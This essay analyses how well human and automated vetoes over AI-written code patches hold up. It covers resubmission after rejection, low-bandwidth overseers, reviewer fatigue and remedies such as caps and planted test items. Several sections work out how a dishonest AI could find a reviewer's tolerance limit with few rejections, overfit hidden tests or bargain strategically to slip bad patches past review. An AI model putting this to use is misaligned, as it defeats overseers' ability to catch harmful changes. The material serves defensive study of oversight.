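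The restricted AI still moved opinion by about 10 points. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Asking it to be as brief as possible while still persuasive roughly halved its word count with no detectable loss of effect, and it kept about two thirds of its factual claims. The AI became clearly less persuasive only when it had to do without evidence and counterarguments. Shorter text may therefore help only if it leaves out much of the argument, but an honest AI would also need that argument to explain a patch.

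Paul Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer, part of a plan to build capable AI out of many small human judgments, takes the idea much further. An overseer splits a task into parts and hands each part to another copy of the overseer, which may split it again. In the high-bandwidth version, each overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever they like. An input such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could turn one overseer against the project, and that overseer could then pass the input on to the others.

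In the low-bandwidth version, each overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite list. An overseer can pass longer material to other copies but can't look at it. Because the list is finite, people could in principle check how an overseer responds to every item, and even replace the overseer with a table of those responses. Christiano guessed that a list of 10^8 inputs would probably be safe and a list of 10^30 probably wouldn't.

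Those figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 27 bits can specify any two words and 100 bits any seven. Ordinary English is more predictable, so the same numbers of bits can specify sentences of about 10 and 38 words. One person checking an input every minute without a break would take 190 years to get through the shorter list, so a large team could finish it. A computer checking a billion inputs a second would take about 30 trillion years to get through the longer one.

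The hope is that an overseer whom nobody can corrupt in one step will stay reliable over any number of steps. But splitting the work into tiny steps makes the overseer less competent. People use a great deal of knowledge that they can't put into words, and much of it works only when they see the whole task. A translator who sees two words at a time can't translate a paragraph well. Someone would have to write explicit instructions for doing the work in tiny steps, so the method would depend much less on the human judgment it was supposed to draw on.

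Christiano has some evidence that tiny steps can go further than one might expect. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. A debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that the ear's edges are two lines meeting at 60 degrees. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may check. He thought an honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds among people interested in the idea are only weak evidence, and a picture is easier to divide into simple claims than a program.

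For the daily patches, this remedy could even create a new risk. A patch with 1,000 bits of freedom would have to be split into at least 38 pieces of 27 bits. Like whole patches, pieces that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, and an overseer who sees only one piece can't detect this. Someone has to check how the pieces fit together, and no one yet knows how to do that in steps of 27 bits.

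A simpler proposal limits the total information a person may receive from an AI. It assumes that a long conversation might bring someone under the AI's control, but that people are psychologically safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, N. If the AI can send only one bit per use, a person can safely use it up to N times.

Nobody knows the value of N. It probably depends on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute could be more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. N also has to cover everything the person can observe, including how long the AI takes to answer. AIs that can coordinate have to share one allowance.

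Existing experiments don't help much with messages that carry few bits. Even the AI that had to write short messages sent about 350 words per conversation, which is over 1,000 bits at the rate Roger and Greenblatt measured for Llama 2's answers. Trials could show that some 100-bit message is dangerous, but they couldn't show that all such messages are safe, because there are 2^100 of them.

The assumption is plausible only if "safe" means that a short message can't damage a person's ability to judge, because a short message can still change what they decide. In the example with the lenient test, the AI's report was a single bit, pass or fail, and it raised approvals from 0 to 60%. To prevent that, the company would have to choose the tests itself.

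## What an AI gains by submitting again after a rejection

A veto keeps a bad patch out of the product, but it doesn't stop the AI from submitting another one. The next attempt may succeed by luck, because a reviewer who caught one bad patch may miss another. The AI may also learn from the rejection what the reviewer will accept. The difference matters when a company chooses a remedy. For example, wiping the AI's memory after each patch prevents it from learning, but the reviewer may still miss a bad patch.

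### Luck

Suppose each bad patch has a 1% chance of getting past the reviewer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* bad patches gets through is then

1 − 0.99^*n*

If a reviewer has a 1% chance of mistakenly approving each bad patch, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.6% for ten patches, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. The AI doesn't need to be clever, or even to know that any patch was rejected. At one patch a day, 100 tries take more than three months, but a coding agent that asks permission for every command might make 100 requests in an afternoon.

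Making *n* tries can raise the chance of any outcome at most *n*-fold. The same limit applies if the AI writes *n* patches independently and chooses one by any rule, because the chosen patch can have a property only if at least one of the *n* has it. If one patch in a million would contain a certain dangerous flaw by accident, choosing among 100 patches raises the chance to at most one in 10,000.

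A hundredfold increase corresponds to log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The average effect of choosing is smaller. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit on how far choosing the highest-scoring of *n* candidates can move the distribution of outputs, measured by relative entropy:

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For 100 candidates, the formula gives 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and shows that it can be too high when the number of possible outputs is limited. With ten equally likely outputs, for instance, selection can shift the distribution by at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, however many candidates there are.

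A company can't control *n* just by limiting submissions, because the AI can compare candidates before it submits any. An AI with a good model of the reviewer could write 1,000 patches, predict the verdict on each, and submit the most promising one, so the reviewer would see only that patch.

### When the reviewer's mistakes are correlated

The 63% figure assumes that each submission of a bad patch has an independent 1% chance of approval. If the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same patch, the AI would have to change a rejected patch to get it approved.

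Mistakes can also cluster in one kind of work. Suppose the reviewer poorly understands a tenth of the code and misses 10% of the bad patches there, but catches every bad patch elsewhere, so the average miss rate is still 1%. If the AI picks a part of the code at random and submits 100 bad patches to it, its chance of getting any through is only 10%, because nine times out of ten it picks a part where the reviewer catches everything. But an AI that knows where the reviewer is weak has a better than even chance after seven tries. Clustering therefore reduces the danger of blind resubmission but increases how much an AI gains from knowing the reviewer's weaknesses.

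Resubmitting can do damage even if the AI isn't trying to. Suppose half the jobs are easy and half are hard. The AI writes a good patch 60% of the time on an easy job and 1% on a hard one. The reviewer approves every good patch and 1% of bad ones, and the AI keeps submitting patches until one is approved.

| Attempt on which the reviewer approves | Share of these approvals that are bad |
|---|---|
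| 1st | 2% |
| 3rd | 9% |
| 5th | 28% |
| 10th | 49% |

The reviewer is equally careful with every submission. Later approvals are less reliable because the AI soon finishes the easy jobs, and on the hard ones, a bad patch that the reviewer approves by mistake is about as common as a good patch.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real code. They had language models write at least 50 solutions to each small programming problem in one set, and at least 200 to each in another. Basic tests stood in for the reviewer, and a much larger group of hidden tests showed which approved solutions were wrong. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the basic tests, mostly on the problems where those tests were poorest.

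They then gave a model 1 point for a correct solution and deducted points for a wrong one that passed. Even with no deduction for extra tries, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the deduction for a wrong solution was more than 1 point, the best number for some weak models was zero. Current models write far better code than those tested, but the basic argument doesn't depend on the model. On any given problem, more tries make it more likely that some solution will pass, but they don't make a passing solution more likely to be correct.

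*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematics. Automatic checks accepted more solutions than people did. The gap was wider on harder problems and remained however many solutions the models produced.

### What the AI can learn from a verdict

On average, an AI can learn no more from a verdict than the verdict's entropy, so if it is 97% sure of approval each time, it learns at most 3.9 bits from 20 verdicts. An AI that is trying to learn quickly will therefore submit patches that it expects the reviewer to reject about half the time.

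Suppose the reviewer tolerates patches that collect data about users, up to some limit, and the limit could be at any of 1,024 positions on a scale. The AI can start in the middle and move up after an approval or down after a rejection. Each verdict halves the number of positions left, so ten verdicts find the limit. About half of them are likely to be rejections, which the company might notice. The AI can also search more discreetly:

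| Most rejections the AI will risk | Submissions it may need |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| No limit | 10 |

If the AI will risk only one rejection, it has to move up one position at a time. If it will risk two, it can start with large steps and switch to small ones after the first rejection. There are 1 + 45 + 990 = 1,036 possible sequences of 45 verdicts with at most two rejections, just enough to distinguish 1,024 positions. At one patch a day, the AI would find the limit in about six weeks, with an approval rate of at least 95%.

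Real reviewers are less consistent than this, so the AI would have to repeat some of its tests. If the reviewer gave the wrong answer 11% of the time, each verdict would carry at most half a bit of information, and a reliable search would take about 20 verdicts or more. An honest AI also needs to learn what its reviewer wants, but a dishonest one can use the same knowledge to submit the worst patch that will still pass.

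Cryptography has a precedent for learning from one-bit answers. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that a server could give away an encrypted message just by reporting whether what it received was correctly formatted. The attack typically needed about a million yes-or-no replies, which for a 1,024-bit key is about a thousandth of a bit of the message per reply. Manger later found an attack on the successor standard that needs a little over 1,000 replies for a key of that size, or nearly one bit per reply.

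The designers of these systems meant the replies as ordinary error messages. Later standards included countermeasures, but after 20 years Böck, Somorovsky and Young still found the weakness in almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains (*Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*). Researchers have also used large numbers of yes-or-no answers to find weaknesses in AI safeguards.

### Reusing the same test cases

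A reviewer may rely on tests that the AI can't see. Suppose the AI's patches contain a program that flags fraudulent payments. The company keeps 10,000 past payments secret, and the reviewer approves a program if it classifies enough of them correctly. The secret payments are a random sample, so the program's accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on payments in general.

For one program written in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading score. With *n* test cases, the chance that the score is off by more than *t* is at most

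2 exp(−2*nt*²)

With 10,000 cases and an error of 3 percentage points (*t* = 0.03), this is about 3 in 100 million.

The guarantee weakens once the AI has seen verdicts that depend on the same cases, because it may have fitted its next program to peculiarities of the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple way to account for this. After *k* yes-or-no answers, the AI can have followed at most 2^*k* paths. The program at the end of each path doesn't depend on which payments are in the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Adding up the chances gives at most

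2^*k* × 2 exp(−2*nt*²)

The limit is about 3% after 20 verdicts but exceeds 100% after 25, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the limit at 3%, the company would have to add about 385 test cases for each further verdict.

If the AI had to write all its programs before seeing any verdict, the multiplier would be the number of programs instead of 2^*k*. By this calculation, the company could then test about a million programs, rather than 20, with the same 3% limit.

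Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this danger in an experiment. They generated random data with 10,000 features and random labels, so no program could truly predict more than 50% of the labels. For each feature that seemed to predict the label in the training data, they checked whether it also did so in a separate test set of 10,000 cases. They then built a program from 500 of the features that passed. The program scored over 63% on that test set, but only about 50% on fresh data.

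### Giving fewer informative answers

A company can reduce the number of paths the AI can follow by making one of the two answers rare, as the earlier cap on rejections does. Dwork and colleagues call this method SparseValidate. If at most *B* of *m* answers can be the rare one, there are at most about *m*^*B* paths.

If the company closes each job at the first approval, the AI sees only rejections until then, so it could have written the whole series of programs in advance. Twenty submissions then produce 20 possible programs instead of about a million, and the chance that any of them gets a misleading score is at most 6 in 10 million. Between jobs, the AI can still learn up to log₂ 21 (about 4.4) bits from the number of tries each job took.

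Organizers of machine-learning competitions face the same problem. Teams submit predictions again and again, and a public leaderboard shows how well each set matches a hidden list of answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a team can improve its score without learning anything about the real task, by submitting random guesses and combining the ones that happen to score well. After *k* submissions, the leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to

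√(*k*/*n*)

Their alternative, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A score can improve by a clear margin only so many times, so most submissions reveal very little. The error is then at most proportional to

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

With 10,000 hidden answers, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by ten but increases the second by only about 10%. No method can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even if the team chooses all its submissions in advance.

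Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so in this case the protection did little harm to honest teams.

A reviewer could apply a similar rule by approving a program only if it beats the current one by at least 10 percentage points. This allows at most ten approvals, however many programs the AI submits. A thousand verdicts would then carry at most 78 bits instead of 1,000, and the company would need about 32,000 test cases for the 3% guarantee instead of 387,000. However, the company would have to turn down every smaller improvement.

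A company that answers every question about its data can't get such protection indefinitely. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) showed that *n* cases are enough to answer a number of adaptive questions that grows exponentially with *n*, but the method takes an impractical amount of computing. The paper's practical method handles about *n*² questions. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can stay accurate for much more than *n*³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about *n*², close to what the practical method achieves.

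In these proofs, the questioner uses the answers to work out which cases are in the sample, then asks a question on which the sample is misleading. The results assume standard cryptography and data with enough detail per case. If each case has a very large number of features, even unlimited computing power doesn't help the answerer. The theorems concern numerical estimates and a questioner who already knows the true distribution, so they don't establish how many verdicts a particular reviewer can safely give. For 10,000 cases, *n*² is 100 million, which nobody will reach at one patch a day, though an automated gate might. The Ladder avoids the barrier because it doesn't give an accurate score for every submission.

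### Bargaining over several proposals

Closing a job at the first approval stops the AI from fitting its programs to the test cases, but the AI can still submit the patch it ranks highest first and move down its ranking after each rejection. Whether this helps the AI depends on how the reviewer responds. In the model of repeated proposals that Ali and colleagues analyze, the reviewer may reject a patch that is better than the default, hoping for an even better one.

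Their two-type example fits the daily patches. Let 0 be the software's current access to the company's network, which is also the default, and let 10 be the access the AI wants. The AI gains one point for each unit of access. A strict reviewer's ideal is 4 and a lenient reviewer's is 6, and each prefers a patch to the default if it brings access closer to their ideal. The strict reviewer is indifferent between 8 and the default, and reviewers here approve when they are indifferent, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The lenient reviewer prefers even 10 to the default. The AI doesn't know which reviewer it faces but thinks there is an 80% chance the reviewer is lenient.

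If the AI can make only one proposal, it can ask for 8, which both reviewers approve, or 10, which only the lenient one approves. Either way it averages 8.

Now suppose the AI can keep proposing patches, and waiting does very little harm to either side. If the reviewer approves the first patch that is no worse than the default, the AI proposes 10 first, then 8 if that is rejected, and averages 9.6. But a lenient reviewer who thinks ahead would rather wait for 8 than approve 10, so an AI that only lowers its proposals averages no more than about 8.

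The AI can do better by starting low. It first proposes slightly less than 2, which the strict reviewer approves because the alternative is repeated proposals of 10. The lenient reviewer dislikes 2 and 10 almost equally, and rejects the first proposal. The rejection shows that the reviewer is lenient, so the AI then proposes 10 and has no reason to propose less. It averages about 8.4. Ali and colleagues call this "leapfrogging".

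They prove a more general result for a proposer that is uncertain about a whole range of possible reviewers. Under certain conditions, a patient proposer can do almost as well as if it could commit in advance to a full series of proposals. The conditions include that the reviewer's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, and that the likely ideals follow a suitably regular distribution. The result also covers a committee that decides by majority, provided the proposer sees only whether a proposal passed.

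However, the same model can have another equilibrium, in which the proposer starts high but gives way quickly, and the reviewer gets close to their ideal unless that ideal is extreme. In some cases the proposer then does worse than with a single final offer. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs, because that depends on what each side expects of the other. It also assumes that both sides reason perfectly. A busy reviewer who judges each patch separately is closer to the case where the AI averages 9.6.

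When an AI submits another patch to a company after a rejection, the new patch isn't necessarily a concession. When the AI leapfrogs, it asks for five times as much in the second patch as in the first.

### What it costs to limit resubmission

#### Fewer submissions

A cap on submissions is the most direct way to limit the chance that a bad patch is approved by luck. If the reviewer misses 1% of bad patches, a bad patch has at most a 4.9% chance of approval in five tries. In the earlier example with easy and hard jobs, a cap of five would let the AI finish 99% of the easy jobs but leave about 90% of the hard ones undone. That may be acceptable because about half of the approvals on hard jobs would have been bad.

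The cap has to cover every copy of the AI that can share what it learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one competitor holds *M* accounts, the Ladder needs about *M* times as much data to guarantee its accuracy. Someone also has to decide what counts as another attempt at the same job, or the AI can get around the cap by dividing a patch differently or giving it a new purpose.

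Making every rejection final limits the AI to one attempt per job. This prevents it from using a rejection to improve its next attempt, but it also permanently discards a good patch with a small mistake. It can also weaken the reviewer's position, because a reviewer who can't expect a better patch has reason to approve anything that beats the default. That gives the AI back its power over the agenda. If the reviewer can credibly hold out for something better, allowing more proposals may produce a better patch.

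#### Less memory

If the AI remembers nothing about earlier verdicts, 20 programs submitted in turn are no more dangerous to the test set than 20 written in advance. It can still succeed by luck, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is still 63%. The AI also can't correct its mistakes, so it may submit the same faulty patch every day.

A company would struggle to erase all of the AI's memory of past verdicts. The AI can read the current code to see which of its patches the reviewer approved. If developers later train the AI on past verdicts, the training restores the erased information. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on an imperfect checker's feedback may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

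#### Fresh reviewers and fresh tests

Assigning a new reviewer after a rejection makes the AI's knowledge of the previous reviewer's habits less useful. But if the AI can resubmit the same patch to a different person each time, it gets a new, independent chance of approval with each submission, which it wouldn't get from a single consistent reviewer. If each of 100 reviewers has an independent 1% chance of missing a flaw, at least one of them will probably miss it. The company could show each new reviewer the earlier rejections, or require the first reviewer to agree before anyone overturns a verdict, but either rule would make the new reviewer less independent.

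Test cases have less of this problem, and for a long time collecting a new set after each use was the only approach researchers knew to be safe. But to test 20 programs this way with a total risk of 3%, the company would need 20 sets of about 4,000 cases, or 80,000 in all. By the calculation above, one set of 10,000 is enough for the same 20 programs if the AI sees only yes-or-no verdicts.

#### Delayed verdicts

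If the company releases its verdicts in batches, the AI has fewer chances to react to them. To find a limit among 1,024 positions, the AI needs ten submissions if it sees each verdict immediately, 62 if the verdicts come in two batches of 31, and 1,023 if they all come in one batch. Batching doesn't make a bad submission less likely to be approved by luck, and it also delays honest work. An urgent security fix would have to wait, and the AI would have to build new patches on top of others that the reviewer might still reject.

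#### Noisy verdicts

Random errors make each verdict less informative, but a company can't safely flip verdicts in both directions, because turning some rejections into approvals would release bad patches. It could instead randomly reject one in five of the patches that the reviewer wanted to approve. That would lower the most information a verdict can carry from 1 bit to about 0.62 bits, but the company would lose a fifth of the good patches.

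Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, uses noise more sparingly. It compares a program's score on the training data with its score on the hidden test set, and adds a little noise to the threshold for calling the two different, so only close cases become unpredictable. If the scores agree, the method confirms this and reveals almost nothing else. If they differ, it releases a noisy version of the hidden score and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the method stops answering, and the company needs new test cases. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the program's apparent advantage over chance within the method's tolerance of 4 percentage points.

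## How often human reviewers reject what they should

Some of the calculations above assumed a reviewer who misses 1% of bad patches. The closest measurements of real people come from a similar task, approving a coding agent's proposed commands, and people miss far more than 1% of the bad ones.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The August 2026 article in which Anthropic reported its 97% approval rate also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

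Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. An AI classifier that allows or blocks each command stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

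Anthropic sells Claude Code, the agent in the study, and the article defends the company's decision to make this classifier the default in place of human approval. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. With a sample this large, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points.

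Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

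The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The rate also excludes people who have stopped reviewing requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to judge the command.

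### A game in which players expect threats

People did much better in a browser game that a developer published in 2026. Players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, and some of the commands are attacks. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the average player missed about a third of the threats, over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The rate depended on the kind of threat:

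| Kind of command | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Planting a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a real one | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | Opening stored cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Anthropic's testers likely did so much worse than the game's players because they weren't expecting a threat. They saw one planted command per session, without warning, whereas about 34% of the commands in the game were threats and players knew to look for them. People who choose to play a security game probably also know more about security than average, and anyone who plays twice can learn the commands. Harder commands can't explain the gap, because even the game's most-missed command got past 64.7% of players, well below the testers'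 86.4% miss rate.

But suspicion also leads players to block safe commands. In 45% of cases, they blocked a harmless command that clears old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

Some commands have no clear right verdict. Players split almost evenly over whether an agent should read a settings file that holds passwords on some machines and nothing sensitive on others. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used three AI personas in place of human reviewers to label 125 agent actions. The cautious persona labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe.

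*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, proposes a more demanding test. Before approving an action, the operator types a prediction of what the agent will do, and the test compares it with what the agent does. The test includes planted misbehavior, such as altered parameters, omitted side effects and misleading summaries. It counts false alarms as well as catches, whereas Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm figure for its testers. Sabri also describes a pilot in high-school computer science classes, but neither abstract reports detection rates. If a company used such predictions in a real veto, it would have to keep them from the AI, because a typed sentence carries far more information than the single bit in an approve-or-reject decision.

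None of this directly measures patch review, which people may take more seriously than a prompt that interrupts other work. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, student programmers rejected between 52% and 70% of the wrong programs.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey relied on self-reports, and heavy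 users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

### Habit, rarity and time

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Approval prompts are especially prone to this because approving almost always turns out fine. The game showed a small version of the effect. Misses rose toward the end of a run, though time pressure may have contributed.

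A separate problem is that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the standard experiment, which Jeremy Wolfe and others published in 2005. People searched pictures for a target. When the share of pictures containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. The usual explanation is that people give up searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and also want more evidence before they report a target.

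*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

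People seem to miss even more when the items they are looking for are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Back doors may appear in an even smaller share of patches.

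Searching a picture is a different task from understanding code, and the effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every picture whether they were right, because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting borderline cases as examples of whatever has become rare. Code reviewers seldom learn about a mistake immediately, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect in patch review.

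Even a vigilant reviewer needs time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions such as patent offices, writes the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items per period, *L* the time needed to review one properly, and *C* the reviewers' total time. A reviewer with six hours a day can give half an hour each to 12 patches. If 36 arrive, either 24 go unread or each gets ten minutes. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who receive less time per application search less and grant more patents, which are on average less valid.

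More accurate AI doesn't necessarily reduce the number of harmful approvals. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5.

That figure assumes reviewers still catch the same share of bad patches. Suppose 1,000 patches a year include 20 bad ones and reviewers catch half, so 10 get through. If the number of patches rises to 3,000 and each is half as likely to be bad, there are 30 bad ones and 15 get through. If the extra work also cuts the catch rate from 50% to 20%, reviewers catch 6 and 24 get through. A company that counted only the bad patches it caught would see the count fall from 10 to 6 and might conclude that its software had become safer.

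Naito's argument applies most strongly where anyone may submit work. A company can limit its own AI's patches to the number its reviewers can handle. At one patch a day, the habit of approving and the rarity of bad patches are likely to matter more than lack of time.

### What a real verdict is worth

A verdict can carry up to one bit, but an inattentive reviewer's verdict gives very little information about whether the item is bad. For example, if half of all items are bad, a reviewer might reject 13.6% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of the good ones. The 3% is an assumption based on the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject.

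The overall rejection rate is then

½ × 0.136 + ½ × 0.03 = 0.083

By the entropy formula *H*(*p*) from the first section, the verdict has an entropy of H(0.083) = 0.413 bits. Most of that remains even for someone who already knows whether the item is bad. For bad items the entropy is H(0.136) = 0.574 bits, and for good ones it is H(0.03) = 0.194 bits, an average of 0.384. The difference is the information that the verdict carries about the item:

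0.413 − 0.384 ≈ 0.03 bits

An approval lowers the chance that the item is bad from 50% to 47%. A rejection raises it to 82%, but rejections are rare.

| Reviewer | Bad items rejected | Good items rejected | Information per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.002 bits |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 3% | 0.03 bits |
| Automated classifier | 89% | 3% | 0.65 bits |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

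The false-rejection rate matters as much as the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejected 13.6% of the bad items and 13.6% of the good ones would provide no information about which items were bad.

Verdicts carry even less information when bad items are rare. If one item in 1,000 is bad, the average tester's verdict carries about 0.00015 bits, and only about one in 220 rejected items is actually bad.

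An inattentive reviewer who takes a bribe can still send one full bit of information with every verdict. Inattention therefore removes most of a veto's protection against bad outputs without reducing how much information a captured reviewer could send.

### Remedies for inattention

#### Reviewing plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They are clearly more engaged with plans, but that doesn't show that they detect more danger, because people also reject a plan when they prefer another approach. An experiment that planted flaws in plans and measured how often users rejected them would show whether they do.

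A plan gives the reviewer context that a single command lacks. The most-missed command in the game, `npm run analyze`, runs whatever script the project's files define under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and players could see this in the agent's history log, just above the prompt. Players missed three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that send data out or run outside code. Reading the full set of changes could help too. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes were less likely to let through four kinds of sensitive action, though more careful people may be more likely both to inspect changes and to stop such actions.

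Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the AI will follow it. Someone or something has to check each step against the plan, and a person who checks every step is back to approving hundreds of prompts.

#### Fewer and weightier decisions

Turan simulated a gate that sends risky actions to a human reviewer who tires. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. Sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. This worked 40% of the time when the gate sent the reviewer most routine actions, and never when it sent about a quarter of them.

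These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan presents them as a reason to run a human study. The curve also assumes that reviewers catch more than Anthropic's testers did, who stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If that figure is typical, even a rested reviewer would miss about five out of six dangerous commands.

Filtering also makes bad items a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by the company's employees. Suppose 100 commands in 100,000 are dangerous, and a filter flags 89% of those and 0.4% of the rest. A human reviewing only the flagged commands would see 489 instead of 100,000, and 18% of them would be dangerous instead of 0.1%.

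But a human who can overrule the filter may approve dangerous commands that it flagged. If the reviewer rejects only 13.6% of the 89 flagged, just 12 of the original 100 are stopped. Even at the rate in the game, only 59 are stopped, compared with 89 if every flagged command stays blocked. In Anthropic's design, a blocked agent usually looks for a safer route on its own, and control returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The filter also makes mistakes, and the earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

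#### Planted test items

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that companies slip known bad items into the queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of travelers' bags. Planted items would also help show whether a falling rejection rate means that the AI is improving or that the reviewer has stopped looking.

Planted test cases may also make the reviewer better at the job. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with a known target among the 250 real ones raised the share of real targets the students found, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to the kind that appeared more often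 in the planted displays. A reviewer who trains on commands that delete everything may therefore get no better at noticing a subtle back door.

Planted items can also lead people to flag more without improving their ability to tell what should be flagged. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared one reader with many planted targets against two readers without them, at about the same total workload. In their more realistic experiment, the planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, and the readers' ability to distinguish targets from non-targets stayed about the same.

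A standard model of detection can be used to estimate how many more good items reviewers would reject if they became more suspicious without getting better at telling good items from bad. It assumes that how dangerous items seem to the reviewer follows one bell curve for good items and another for bad ones, and that the reviewer rejects any item that seems more dangerous than some threshold. A reviewer who rejects 13.6% of bad items and 3% of good ones could catch half of the bad items by lowering the threshold, but would then reject about 22% of the good ones. Matching the classifier's 89% would mean rejecting about 67% of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does.

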